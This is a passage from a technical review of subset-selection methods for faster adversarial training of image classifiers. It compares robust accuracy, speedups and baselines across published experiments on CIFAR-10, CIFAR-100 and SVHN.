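With GradMatch, robust accuracy fell in four of the eight settings and rose in the other four. With CRAIG, it fell in seven, by between 0.5 and 3.7 points. In the eighth, a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by almost 4 points with both methods.

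### Why a subset can appear to improve robustness

In that exception, the full-data model was unusually weak. It kept 41.39% accuracy under 50-step PGD, whereas Dong and colleagues measured 48.1% for plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which is the harder test. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95% under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of the ResNet-18, at the mildest of four noise levels. The subset model's 45.23% under PGD is also below both figures. This suggests that something harmed the full-data run more than the subset run, so the result is little evidence that discarding images makes a well-trained model more robust.

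Robust overfitting is the most likely cause, because the run continued for 40 epochs after its first learning-rate cut. A model trained on half the images makes half as many updates in those epochs, so it has less time to overfit. Full-data training also scored higher on the larger network when Dolatabadi and colleagues halved its schedule. The low initial learning rate, a tenth of that in the TRADES run, may also have held back both ResNet-18 models.

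For the WideResNet trained with TRADES, the apparent gain of 2.75 points depends on the solver. GradMatch reached 47.83% and CRAIG 43.79%, with the same number of images and almost the same training time. This 4-point gap is larger than any difference between subset and full-data training in the table. The conference paper by Dolatabadi and colleagues says the ResNet-18 results are averages over five runs, but the main tables give no measure of variation. They kept all other settings the same for the full and subset runs, and note that tuning the settings to the subset might improve its results, though tuning might also improve the full-data results.

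### Results under AutoAttack

Li and colleagues' experiments show the loss more clearly because they used AutoAttack and started from a stronger model. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, kept 30% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100, and selected a new subset every 20 epochs. The table gives their results with TRADES, including runs with BulletTrain. PGD again uses 50 steps, 10 restarts and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

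| Dataset and method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| All images, full attack | 82.73% | 51.83% | 49.06% | 416 | – |
| BulletTrain | 84.60% | 50.82% | 47.93% | 193 | 2.16 |
| Adv-GLISTER, 30% | 77.62% | 46.06% | 41.61% | 121 | 3.45 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 30% | 75.67% | 45.96% | 42.19% | 138 | 3.01 |
| Adv-GLISTER and BulletTrain | 79.21% | 44.52% | 40.77% | 73 | 5.66 |
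| Adv-GRAD-MATCH and BulletTrain | 77.57% | 45.13% | 41.94% | 87 | 4.76 |
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| All images, full attack | 55.85% | 27.35% | 23.39% | 388 | – |
| BulletTrain | 59.43% | 28.08% | 23.85% | 174 | 2.23 |
| Adv-GLISTER, 50% | 51.26% | 24.78% | 20.57% | 203 | 1.91 |
| Adv-GRAD-MATCH, 50% | 51.03% | 24.60% | 20.42% | 206 | 1.88 |
| Adv-GLISTER and BulletTrain | 53.54% | 23.91% | 20.02% | 106 | 3.67 |
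| Adv-GRAD-MATCH and BulletTrain | 52.98% | 24.24% | 20.17% | 106 | 3.67 |

On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 7 points and clean accuracy by 5 to 7. On CIFAR-100, it lowered AutoAttack accuracy by about 3 points, from only 23.39% with the full data. The relative losses in AutoAttack accuracy were therefore closer, at about 15% on CIFAR-10 and 12 to 13% on CIFAR-100.

These losses don't fit the abstract, in which Li and colleagues say that pruning gives "similar or superior robust (and clean) accuracy". None of their pruned models matched its full-data counterpart in clean accuracy or under AutoAttack. With MART on CIFAR-10, for example, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 46.94% with full training to 39.86% with Adv-GLISTER and 40.98% with Adv-GRAD-MATCH. The clearest case of superior robustness is Adv-GRAD-MATCH with MART on CIFAR-100, which scored 26.11% under PGD, compared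 with 25.08% for full training. Under AutoAttack, however, it scored 21.24%, compared with 22.66% for full training.

The body of the paper states more clearly than its abstract that both kinds of accuracy fall. It emphasizes that the pruned TRADES models beat BulletTrain under PGD at a limit of 16/255, scoring 16.52% and 17.49% against 16.05%. However, ordinary TRADES trained on all the images scored 19.43% in the same test. *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) reviews this work and the adversarial GradMatch of Dolatabadi and colleagues, and concludes that the methods save time but substantially reduce performance.

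Pruning looks even less attractive when compared with BulletTrain. On CIFAR-10, BulletTrain more than halved the training time and raised clean accuracy, but lost 1.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy. Pruning saved more time but lost six times as much robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, BulletTrain was faster than either pruning method and more accurate on every measure in the table, so someone using TRADES on this dataset would have had no reason to prune half the images instead.

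Robust accuracy differs more between the two groups' full-data models than between the full-data and pruned-data models of either group. Under very similar PGD tests on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' full-data TRADES model scored 51.83%, and Dolatabadi and colleagues' scored 44.19%. Even Li and colleagues' models trained on only 30% of the images scored higher than Dolatabadi and colleagues' full-data model. Part of the gap may come from how the TRADES loss was balanced between clean accuracy and robustness, since the less robust model had higher clean accuracy. A small loss from pruning the data for a weak model is therefore poor evidence that the loss would also be small for a strong one.

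### How can 30% of the data give a speedup of 3.45?

If every image takes the same time to process, training on 30% of them can be at most 1/0.3 = 3.33 times as fast as training on all of them, and the time spent selecting the subset should lower this to about 2.9. Adv-GRAD-MATCH's speedup of 3.01 is below the 3.33 limit, but Adv-GLISTER's is above it.

Adv-GLISTER's validation set probably explains this. If Li and colleagues kept 30% of the 45,000 images outside it, the model trained on 13,500 images, or 27% of the original set, which limits the speedup to 3.70 times. The measured time per epoch averages 29% of a full epoch, leaving 2% for selection, or about 0.4 of a full epoch each time the method selects. This is low but possible, because the objective uses adversarial examples of only the 5,000 validation images, though the solver also needs gradients for the training images.

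At least some of Li and colleagues' speedups include selection time. In another experiment, they trained for 200 epochs with either four or nine selections, keeping the subset fraction the same. The five extra selections lowered the speedup from 3.15 to 2.93 for Adv-GLISTER and from 2.83 to 2.75 for Adv-GRAD-MATCH. This difference must come from selection, which implies that each selection took about 0.95 times as long as a full epoch with Adv-GLISTER and 0.4 times as long with Adv-GRAD-MATCH.

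The speedup is 2.93 in the 200-epoch run but 3.45 in the 100-epoch runs. The longer run makes nine selections, at the same interval as the shorter runs, so the relative time per epoch should hardly change. Either the timings vary by this much or the headline figures leave out part of the selection time.

It is also unclear what the model trained on before the first selection. If it used all the images for the first 20 of 100 epochs, the overall speedup would be only about 2.1. A random initial subset would avoid this slowdown, but the time per epoch may cover only the epochs after selection began. Until someone measures the whole run, 2.7 to 2.9 is a safer estimate of the speedup with 30% of the data than 3.45, and it agrees better with the formula.

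Time per epoch can also be misleading because pruned models benefit from more epochs. When Li and colleagues doubled the run to 200 epochs, the AutoAttack accuracy of Adv-GRAD-MATCH rose from 42.19% to 43.63%. At a speedup of 2.75, those 200 epochs take as long as 73 epochs on the full set. The longer run is therefore only 1.4 times as fast as ordinary 100-epoch full-set training, and its robust accuracy is still 5.4 points lower.

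### Subset size and selection interval

Li and colleagues also varied the subset fraction on CIFAR-10. The accuracies below are measured under a 50-step PGD attack, and the speedups are predictions from the first formula when the subset is selected every 20 epochs.

| Images kept | Predicted speedup | Adv-GLISTER, TRADES | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, TRADES | Adv-GLISTER, MART | Adv-GRAD-MATCH, MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
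| 10% | 6.7 | 38.36% | 35.88% | 30.31% | 39.39% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 46.06% | 45.76% | 46.25% | 47.07% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 48.18% | 47.85% | 48.11% | 50.61% |
| 70% | 1.3 | 49.36% | 49.17% | 47.15% | 51.98% |
| 100% | 1 | 51.83% | 51.83% | 52.59% | 52.59% |

Accuracy drops steeply when training uses less than 30% of the images, the fraction Li and colleagues recommend as the best compromise for CIFAR-10. Above 30% it rises more slowly but doesn't level off. With TRADES, going from 70% to 100% of the images still adds about 2.5 points, more than going from 30% to 50% does. If a large part of CIFAR-10 were redundant for adversarial training, a good selection rule should be able to leave it out without loss. The strongest evidence for redundancy is MART with Adv-GRAD-MATCH, which lost only 0.6 points when trained on 70% of the images and saved about a quarter of the training time.

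With MART, Adv-GLISTER did worse at 70% than at 50%, which is hard to explain except as variation between runs, so differences of about a point in this table are weak evidence. AutoAttack showed larger losses at 30% and would probably do so at the other sizes.

Dolatabadi and colleagues found the same overall pattern with TRADES. Reducing the subset from 50% to 10% made training faster but raised both clean and robust error. With either solver, using a warm start and selecting whole batches gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

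Dolatabadi and colleagues tested more frequent selection by training a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD on half of CIFAR-10, using a schedule half the usual length. Full-data training on the same schedule took 1,024 minutes and reached 48.86% accuracy under PGD attack.

| Selection interval | GradMatch, robust accuracy | CRAIG, robust accuracy | GradMatch, speedup | Predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
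| Every epoch | 49.77% | 50.06% | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| 5 epochs | 49.12% | 50.25% | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 10 epochs | 48.98% | 48.90% | 1.96 | 1.96 |

The predictions use the formula with skipped epochs and a one-step selection attack, and they match the measurements closely. Selecting every 5 epochs instead of every 10 hardly lengthened training, so the shorter interval seems sensible here. But this depends on the one-step attack. With the 10-step attack used in training, selecting at every epoch after the warm start would have reduced the speedup to about 1.1. Selecting more often also helps only a little, since going from the longest interval to the shortest gained 0.8 points for GradMatch and 1.2 for CRAIG.

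In the 200-epoch runs of Li and colleagues, selecting the subset nine times instead of four raised AutoAttack accuracy by 2.0 points for Adv-GLISTER and 0.6 for Adv-GRAD-MATCH, and clean accuracy by 3.0 and 2.0 points. This seems worthwhile, since it reduced the speedup by only 7% and 3%. With four selections, the interval between them was 40 epochs, so the subset had more time to become outdated than in the WideResNet experiments.

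### Combining pruning with other accelerations

Dolatabadi and colleagues combined pruning with a stable version of single-step training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and keeping half the data.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, all images | 86.20% | 47.54% | 31.1 |
| Single-step, CRAIG half | 82.56% | 47.77% | 16.7 |
| Single-step, GradMatch half | 82.53% | 47.88% | 16.4 |

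Pruning again cut training time by almost half and left robust accuracy about the same, but clean accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The robust accuracies are presumably under the same 50-step PGD attack as the paper's other ℓ∞ results. In this setting, a selection takes about as long as a full epoch because the training attack has only one step. Selecting every 5 epochs in the last part of a 60-epoch run should reduce the time to about 57% of full single-step training, and the measured time was 53%.

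The first row weakens the case for pruning more. Single-step training on every image took 31 minutes, while 10-step PGD training on the half selected by GradMatch took 148. Yet the single-step model was 5.5 points better in clean accuracy and 2.3 points better in robust accuracy. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that single-step methods can collapse through catastrophic overfitting and apply only to the ℓ∞ norm. They also found that, across attacks of different strengths, the GradMatch model behaved more like a model with full PGD training than the single-step model did. These are reasonable arguments for pruning where single-step training fails. For ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, however, resembling the full PGD model is no advantage if that model is less robust than the single-step one.

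Single-step methods have also improved. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a single-step method, DDG, that outperforms MART and another multi-step method on CIFAR-10 with about a tenth of the computation. The multi-step methods reached 54.83% and 56.37% robust accuracy under 10-step PGD. An attack this short can overstate robustness, so this comparison alone doesn't establish that DDG is better. But if DDG also outperforms them under AutoAttack, multi-step training that pruning made two or three times as fast would still be several times slower than DDG, and less accurate.

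Combining BulletTrain with pruning gives a smaller speedup than the product of their separate speedups. On CIFAR-10 with TRADES, that product is about 7.5 for BulletTrain and Adv-GLISTER, but Li and colleagues measured 5.66. For BulletTrain and Adv-GRAD-MATCH, the product is 6.5 and the measured speedup is 4.76. Selection accounts for part of the shortfall if it still uses the full attack. Another part may come from the mix of images. BulletTrain saves time mainly on images that already resist attack, and Li and colleagues found fewer of these at the end of training with pruned data than with the full set.

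When the two methods are combined, pruning lowers accuracy much more than BulletTrain does. Adding BulletTrain to a run that already used pruning made an epoch about 1.6 times as fast and lowered AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 0.8 points. Adding pruning at this subset size to a run that already used BulletTrain gave a further speedup of 2.2 to 2.6 times but lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points. BulletTrain is therefore worth considering for anyone who has decided to prune. With MART, BulletTrain on its own was less effective, lowering accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.2 points for a speedup of 1.65 times.

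### What a fair report of a speedup must state

Anyone who reports a speedup from pruning should give readers enough detail to work out where it came from and what it cost:

- **The time for the whole run.** This includes the warm start, every selection and any earlier training needed to score the images. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) introduces EasyCore, which chooses images by how the model represents their features over the course of training, and reports more robust models than competing coresets give. The time saved also depends on how long it took to observe that training.
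- **How much training took place.** Readers need the number of epochs on the full set and on the subset, including any that the program skipped, as well as the number of images after setting aside a validation set. Without these numbers, they can't tell whether a short run reflects good selection or simply less training.
- **The selection settings.** The interval and the number of attack steps used for selection can change the speedup considerably, as can the number of attack steps used for training. The hardware matters for times in minutes, although Dolatabadi and colleagues expect ratios between runs to be similar across machines.
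- **Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, with their variation over several runs.** PGD results are useful as an addition but shouldn't stand alone.
- **Which checkpoint produced each score.** *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* gives results for the best and the final checkpoint separately, which makes robust overfitting visible. Researchers should choose the best checkpoint with held-out images rather than the test set, and in the same way for the full and the pruned model.
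- **A strong alternative at the same cost.** The full-data model should match published results for its architecture. The comparison should also include single-step training, BulletTrain and a shorter full-data run, since a user who wants to save time can choose any of these.

The most useful single figure would be the time each method needs to reach a given AutoAttack accuracy. None of Li and colleagues' pruned CIFAR-10 models reached the 49.06% of full training in 100 or 200 epochs, so there would be no time to report for them at that accuracy.

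## Does careful selection beat a random subset or shorter training?

Training on a selected half of the data changes which images the model trains on and also halves the number of updates. If accuracy holds up, the selection rule may be the reason, or half the training may have been enough. Comparison with a random subset of the same size shows whether it matters which images the rule picks. Comparison with training on all the data for fewer epochs, in the same total time, shows whether leaving images out helps.

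A selection rule might choose a better half of the training images than random sampling would and still do worse than training on every image for half as many epochs. For someone who only wants to save time, shorter training is the more important comparison, because halving the number of epochs requires no solver, no extra attacks and almost no programming.

### Fixed and redrawn random subsets

A random subset can stay fixed for the whole run or change during training. If each epoch uses half of CIFAR-10, a 100-epoch run uses each image in 50 epochs on average either way. However, a fixed subset uses the same half in all 100 epochs and never uses the rest, while a subset redrawn every epoch uses every image in about 50.

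| Run | Images used at least once | Epochs per image, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Random half, fixed once | 25,000 | 50 ± 50 |
| Random half, redrawn every 20 epochs | about 48,400 | 50 ± 22 |
| Random half, redrawn every epoch | 50,000 | 50 ± 5 |
| All images, 50 epochs | 50,000 | 50 ± 0 |

Training on a random half of the data, redrawn every epoch, is almost the same as training on all the data for half as many epochs. Both make the same number of updates on the same images. If the learning rate falls at the same points in the run, they differ only by chance in the order of the images and how often each one appears. A selection rule that loses to shorter training would therefore probably also lose to a random subset redrawn every epoch.

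A fixed random subset is a weaker baseline than one redrawn during training. It never uses the other 25,000 images. By ordinary sampling theory, the average gradient of a random half is typically about 20 times closer to the full average than the gradient of a single batch of 128 images. This close match limits how much a solver such as GradMatch can improve on random selection. But the errors of individual batches largely cancel over an epoch, whereas the error of a fixed subset keeps pushing the model in much the same direction. Redrawing the subset makes its error average out too.

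Comparing a refreshed selected subset with a fixed random one would be unfair, because refreshing exposes the model to more images, which adds to any benefit of careful selection. Redrawing a random subset takes almost no computation, so the random control should change at least as often as the selected subset, preferably every epoch.

GradMatch fits a weight to each image or batch it picks, while a random subset normally has equal weights. If GradMatch does better, the fitted weights may be the reason, as they partly were in the earlier example with four images. Fitting weights to the random subset as well would isolate the effect of which images are chosen.

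Random selection is a strong baseline. For ordinary training, Shinde and Madabhushi count it among the top methods at moderate subset sizes in DeepCore, a library of coreset selection methods. In adversarial training, random selection beat the loss-based rule of Kaufmann and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Pruning by Dong and colleagues' learning stability score beat random removal, but computing the score requires complete training runs before pruning can begin.

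### Gradient matching against random selection

Dolatabadi and colleagues compared GradMatch with random selection in TRADES training and found that GradMatch gave a lower robust error for any given subset size. This is the most direct evidence that gradient matching does better than random selection in adversarial training. It is hard to say how much better, because they plot relative robust error against speedup and don't give the subset sizes or margins in the text.

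The text also doesn't specify whether the random subset changed during training. If they replaced only the solver in their training loop, they would have redrawn the random subset at each selection, which happened every 20 epochs in their main TRADES run. If they drew it once, GradMatch had the advantage of training on more images. Neither version is as strong a baseline as a subset redrawn every epoch.

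Comparing subsets of equal size also slightly favours GradMatch, because it has to generate adversarial examples for the full training set to choose its subset, while random selection doesn't. In the main 100-epoch TRADES run, selection took about as much computation as three epochs on the full training set. GradMatch with half the images would then use about 53% of the computation of full training, which is enough to train on a random 53% of the images.

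This matters for small subsets but hardly at all for large ones. At 10%, the random subset could grow to 13%, or almost a third more images. Li and colleagues' TRADES results rose by 8 to 10 points when the subset grew from 10% to 30%. If that rise was even, the extra images would add 1.2 to 1.5 points of robust accuracy. A small advantage for GradMatch at equal subset size could therefore disappear if both methods were given equal time.

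A model trained on a random subset may perform similarly to one trained on a selected subset partly because both spent much of their training on all the data during the warm start.

### The halved-schedule experiment

Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested halving the number of epochs. They trained a WideResNet-28-10 with PGD on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and halved every setting measured in epochs, including the points at which the learning rate drops. The subsets contained 50% of CIFAR-10 and 30% of SVHN. The table compares these runs with the corresponding runs on the original schedule, with robust accuracy again measured under a 50-step PGD attack.

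| Training data | Robust accuracy, original schedule | Minutes | Robust accuracy, half schedule | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 45.49% | 2,713 | 48.86% | 1,024 |
| CIFAR-10, CRAIG half | 41.78% | 1,365 | 48.90% | 517 |
| CIFAR-10, GradMatch half | 42.16% | 1,364 | 48.98% | 523 |
| SVHN, all images | 45.25% | 2,714 | 47.69% | 1,431 |
| SVHN, CRAIG 30% | 43.04% | 887 | 48.91% | 361 |
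| SVHN, GradMatch 30% | 45.47% | 874 | 47.88% | 394 |

On CIFAR-10, halving the number of epochs worked better than pruning the data and keeping the original schedule. The full-data model trained for half as many epochs had 6.7 points more robust accuracy than the GradMatch model and 7.1 points more than the CRAIG model. Its clean accuracy was 86.79%, more than 3 points above either. It also outperformed the full-data model trained on the original schedule, by 3.4 points of robust accuracy and half a point of clean accuracy.

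The comparison is nearly equal in computation. Training on half the images for the original 120 epochs takes about 23,400 updates with batches of 128, as does training on all of them for 60 epochs. Selection on CIFAR-10 adds less computation than one full epoch, if it used a one-step attack as in the ResNet-18 run.

A random half redrawn every epoch of the original schedule would have been nearly equivalent to the 60-epoch full run, so it should have reached a robust accuracy of about 49%, well above the 42% of the carefully chosen halves. This estimate is inferred from the 60-epoch run, not measured. It seems to conflict with the TRADES comparison, in which GradMatch beat random selection, but a carefully chosen subset may be better than a random one held for equally long and still be worse than a random one that keeps changing.

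SVHN has no such equal-time comparison. The subset runs on the original schedule took about 880 minutes, while training on all the data for half the schedule took 1,431 minutes, over 60% longer. This half-schedule model was 2.2 points more robust than the GradMatch model and 4.7 points more robust than the CRAIG model. A fair control would have been training on all of SVHN for about 39 epochs.

Pruning does much better in the second column of robust accuracies. On the half schedule, keeping half of CIFAR-10 halved the training time again and left robust accuracy unchanged, but clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower with GradMatch and 3.6 points lower with CRAIG. Shortening the run and pruning the data can therefore be combined. Together they reduced the computation to about a quarter of the original and produced models that were more robust than the original full-data model.

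The short subset runs took about as long as 30 epochs on all of CIFAR-10 would have taken, but Dolatabadi and colleagues do not report a 30-epoch full-data run. If such a run also reached 49% while keeping more of the clean accuracy, the solver would again have been unnecessary. Full-data training must become too short at some point, since a model can't learn the task in one or two epochs. Pruning would be useful if subset models stayed accurate at training times too short for full-data models.

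### Why did half the epochs take 38% of the time?

Halving the epochs should halve the training time. On SVHN it cut the time by 47%, and on CIFAR-10 it cut the time for the full-data run by 62%.

The unusually slow runs seem to be those on CIFAR-10 with the original schedule. SVHN has 73,257 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, so an epoch on SVHN should take nearly 1.5 times as long. The SVHN run took 1.4 times as long as the CIFAR-10 run on the half schedule, and 1.3 times as long with a ResNet-18. But with the WideResNet on the original schedule, the runs on the two datasets took the same time to within a minute. At the speed of the half-schedule run, the original-schedule run on CIFAR-10 would have taken about 2,050 minutes instead of 2,713.

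The CIFAR-10 subset runs on the original schedule were slow by almost the same proportion, so the computing environment was probably the cause. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that exact times vary with the device, its drivers and the software libraries. Their own reported time for PGD training of a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 fell from 625 minutes in their first results in 2021 to 293 minutes in the journal article, although other settings may also have changed.

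The long subset runs took 1,365 minutes and the short full-data run took 1,024, which makes shorter training look 25% faster. At equal processing speed, the subset runs would have taken about 1,030 minutes. This correction removes the apparent time advantage of shorter training, but the 7-point difference in robust accuracy remains.

The SVHN times have a different problem. On the half schedule, the subset runs were 3.6 and 4.0 times as fast as the full-data run, but the limit for a 30% subset is 3.3. Either the machine was faster during the subset runs, or these runs included less training than the settings imply. Comparing attack steps and updates is safer here than comparing minutes.

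### Robust overfitting as an explanation

Halving the schedule raised robust accuracy in every row of the table, by 2.4 to 7.1 points. The most likely reason is robust overfitting, but the tables can't confirm this because they give one score per run, not the accuracy at each epoch. This explanation also holds only if those scores were measured at the end of training rather than at the best epoch.

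Several details are consistent with robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, halving the schedule changed clean accuracy by less than a point, so the shorter runs mainly preserved robustness rather than producing better classifiers overall. The size of the change in robust accuracy is also plausible, since Rice and colleagues' model lost 8.2 points of robust accuracy between its best epoch and its last. Robust overfitting usually begins after the first cut in the learning rate. On SVHN, the long runs continued for 45 epochs after that cut, and the short runs for only about half as long.

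Overfitting could also explain why training on the selected halves went so badly on the original CIFAR-10 schedule. It used as many updates as the short full-data run, so a lack of training can't account for the gap. But if the selection interval was 20 epochs, as in the ResNet-18 run, the model trained on the same 25,000 images 20 times in a row. It may have learned to resist attacks on those images without becoming more robust on new ones. On the half schedule, the subset changed every 10 epochs, so the model repeated it fewer times.

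The more frequent selection is unlikely to explain a gain of 7 points, even if it also helped in other ways, such as by keeping the gradient match up to date. On the half schedule, selecting every epoch instead of every 10 epochs added only about a point. The selection interval also can't explain why the full-data models improved, since they had no subset to refresh.

The ResNet-18 results complicate this account. With PGD training on CIFAR-10, the selected half beat the full set by almost 4 points on the original schedule, whereas with the WideResNet it lost by more than 3. Repetition may have harmed the WideResNet more because a larger network can memorize a subset more easily, but this is a guess. The two results show that overfitting can distort a comparison in either direction. The full-data model makes more updates and has longer to overfit, while the subset model has fewer distinct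 images to learn from at any one time.

Recording robust accuracy on held-out images at every epoch would help show why the long full-data run did worse. If its accuracy reached about 49% soon after the first learning-rate cut and then declined, overfitting would explain most of the gap. Early stopping would then be another alternative to pruning. In the ResNet-18 schedule, which first cuts the learning rate at epoch 80 of 120, stopping at epoch 85 would save 29% of the training time while still using every image.

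### Single runs and untuned learning rates

The differences on the half schedule are too small to rank the methods. On CIFAR-10, the subsets beat full training by 0.04 and 0.12 points, and on SVHN by 0.19 and 1.22. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not report the number of runs or any measure of variation for the WideResNet results. These results suggest that robust accuracy did not fall noticeably, but they do not show that selection improved it.

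Their two papers suggest how much such figures can vary. The table compares their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the subset runs used half the images.

| Training and data | Robust accuracy, 2021 paper | Robust accuracy, journal article |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, all images | 45.11% | 41.39% |
| PGD, CRAIG half | 45.43% | 45.07% |
| PGD, GradMatch half | 47.04% | 45.23% |
| TRADES, all images | 37.63% | 44.19% |
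| TRADES, CRAIG half | 35.18% | 41.45% |
| TRADES, GradMatch half | 35.32% | 41.52% |

Dolatabadi and colleagues first reported that CRAIG gained 0.3 points over full-data training with PGD, and later reported a gain of 3.7. Almost all of this difference comes from the full-data model, which scored much lower in the later figures. With TRADES, every score rose by more than 6 points between the two sets of figures, but the loss from pruning stayed between 2.3 and 2.7 points. The TRADES loss therefore looks fairly reliable in this setting, but the apparent gain with PGD does not.

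Learning rates may matter as much as the choice of images. Dolatabadi and colleagues used the same settings for the full and subset runs, although a run with half as many updates might need a higher learning rate or a later cut. But tuning helps full-data training too. The half schedule changed only the length of the full-data CIFAR-10 run and raised its robust accuracy by 3.4 points, about as much as pruning had lowered it on the original schedule. A fair test would give both methods the same amount of computation and tune the learning rate and its schedule separately for each.

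The two controls also come from different experiments. The random comparison uses TRADES, and the halved schedule uses PGD with no random subset. Neither experiment trains on a random half of CIFAR-10 with the short schedule, which would be the most informative test of selection. That run would take about 510 minutes and might well reach about 49%, since CRAIG, GradMatch and the full dataset all did on that schedule.

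## Does subset selection work without labels, against other attacks and on larger models?

Most of the experiments so far trained classifiers on labelled images and limited how far an attack could change the pixel values. Subset selection also saves time when training on unlabelled images or against attacks with a different kind of limit. Researchers have also run it on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs. How much robustness it preserves there is less certain, partly because some of the full-data runs are missing.

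### Adversarial contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images to produce representations, which are lists of numbers that describe an image. For every image in a batch, the procedure creates two random variants, for example by cropping the image or changing its colours. It trains the network to give these two variants similar representations and to give variants of different images dissimilar ones. If v and v′ represent the two variants of one image, the loss for v is

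$$-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(v,v')/t}}{\sum_{u} e^{\mathrm{sim}(v,u)/t}}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity, t is a constant, and the sum covers every other variant in the batch. Afterwards, a much smaller labelled dataset is enough to train a classifier on top of the representations.

Adversarial contrastive learning (ACL) attacks both variants with PGD to raise this loss, then trains on the attacked and the clean versions. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) describes the combination as a very complex optimization problem. ACL is also slow. *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 42.8 hours for ACL on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, compared with 5.2 hours for PGD training with labels. The main reason is that ACL ran for 1,000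 epochs instead of 120.

Most of the difficulty scores described earlier can't be computed for a contrastive model trained without labels. The classification loss, learning stability, the output gap and signed prediction variance all compare the model's output with the correct label. Entropy needs no label, but it needs class probabilities, which a contrastive model doesn't produce. The contrastive loss can't score an image on its own because it depends on the other images in the batch.

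Xu and colleagues say that earlier coreset methods all require labels. That claim seems too strong for gradient matching, which only needs the gradient of whatever loss the model trains on. A solver such as GradMatch could in principle match the contrastive gradients of whole batches, but Xu and colleagues don't test this.

### Representational divergence

Their own method, robustness-aware coreset selection (RCS), measures how far an attack can move an image's representation. Let h be the network's output for an image. The representational divergence is

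$$\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} d\big(h_\theta(x'),\,h_\theta(x)\big)$$

where d is a measure of distance, by default the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The formula resembles the second term of TRADES. The choice of distance hardly matters. With two alternatives to the default, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.15 points.

RCS looks for the subset S that gives the lowest total divergence on an unlabelled validation set U after training:

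$$\min_{|S|\le kN}\;\sum_{x\in U}\ell_{\mathrm{RD}}(x;\theta_S)$$

Here N is the number of training images, k is the subset fraction, and θ_S is the set of parameters learned by running ACL on S. This is the same two-level problem as in Adv-GLISTER, with representational divergence in place of the labelled validation loss.

A network that gave every image the same representation would have zero divergence, but no classifier could use that representation. RCS avoids this because it uses the divergence only to choose images. It still trains the network with the contrastive loss, which penalizes identical representations for different images.

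### The greedy search

As in GLISTER, a single gradient step replaces full training on each candidate subset. The search then works on a temporary copy of the model:

1. Split the training set into batches and compute the gradient of the ACL loss for each.
2. Attack the validation images and compute the gradient of their total divergence.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest inner product with the validation gradient.
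4. Move the copy one step along the chosen batch's gradient, and return to step 2 until the subset is full.

The inner product plays the same role as in GLISTER, but the move in step 4 changes the validation gradient after every pick, so later picks depend on earlier ones. With batches of 512, choosing 20% of CIFAR-10 takes about 98 gradient computations on training batches and 19 on the validation set.

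Xu and colleagues support the greedy search with a theorem. Let G(S) be minus the total divergence after one step on S. Greedy algorithms have guarantees for functions that always increase as the subset grows and whose gains don't grow too much along the way (weak submodularity). G need not behave like this, so the proof adds a constant σ for every image in the subset. Since all subsets of the same size receive the same bonus, the best one stays the best. If G* is the best possible value, the greedy subset Ŝ satisfies

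$$G(\hat S)\;\ge\;G^*-(G^*+kN\sigma)\,e^{-1/(2\sigma-1)}$$

This guarantee is too weak to explain why the method works, so the case for RCS has to come from experiments. The proof requires σ to be greater than 1, and a larger σ makes the guarantee worse. If σ is almost 1, the subset has 10,000 images, and the lowest achievable total divergence is 500, the theorem guarantees only a total below about 4,000, which is eight times the optimum.

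### Results on CIFAR-10

The main experiments trained on all the images for 100 epochs and then on a subset that was reselected every 20 epochs. To save time, selection used a three-step attack instead of the five-step training attack, with larger steps so that it could change an image by as much. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training a linear classifier on clean images, with the rest of the network frozen. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack. Results are medians of three runs, except in the full-data rows, which use published pretrained weights.

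| Images kept for ACL | Hours | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42.8 | 78.87% | 39.19% |
| 5%, random | 6.5 | 67.45% | 22.96% |
| 5%, RCS | 7.6 | 72.56% | 32.49% |
| 10%, random | 8.3 | 70.68% | 27.19% |
| 10%, RCS | 9.3 | 74.67% | 34.30% |
| 20%, random | 11.8 | 72.01% | 29.87% |
| 20%, RCS | 13.0 | 75.96% | 37.21% |

With 20% of the images, RCS made training 3.3 times as fast and lost 2.0 points of robust accuracy. It beat random selection by 7 to 10 points at every subset size. RCS with 5% of the images was both faster and more robust than random selection with 20%, so the extra time for selection can't explain its advantage.

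Extending the initial full-data phase to 300 epochs brought RCS to 39.01%, almost level with full training, in 19.6 hours. The matching random run reached 31.62%. Xu and colleagues don't report a shorter run on all the data for comparison. Training on every image for 300 epochs would take about 13 hours, the same as RCS with 20% of the data.

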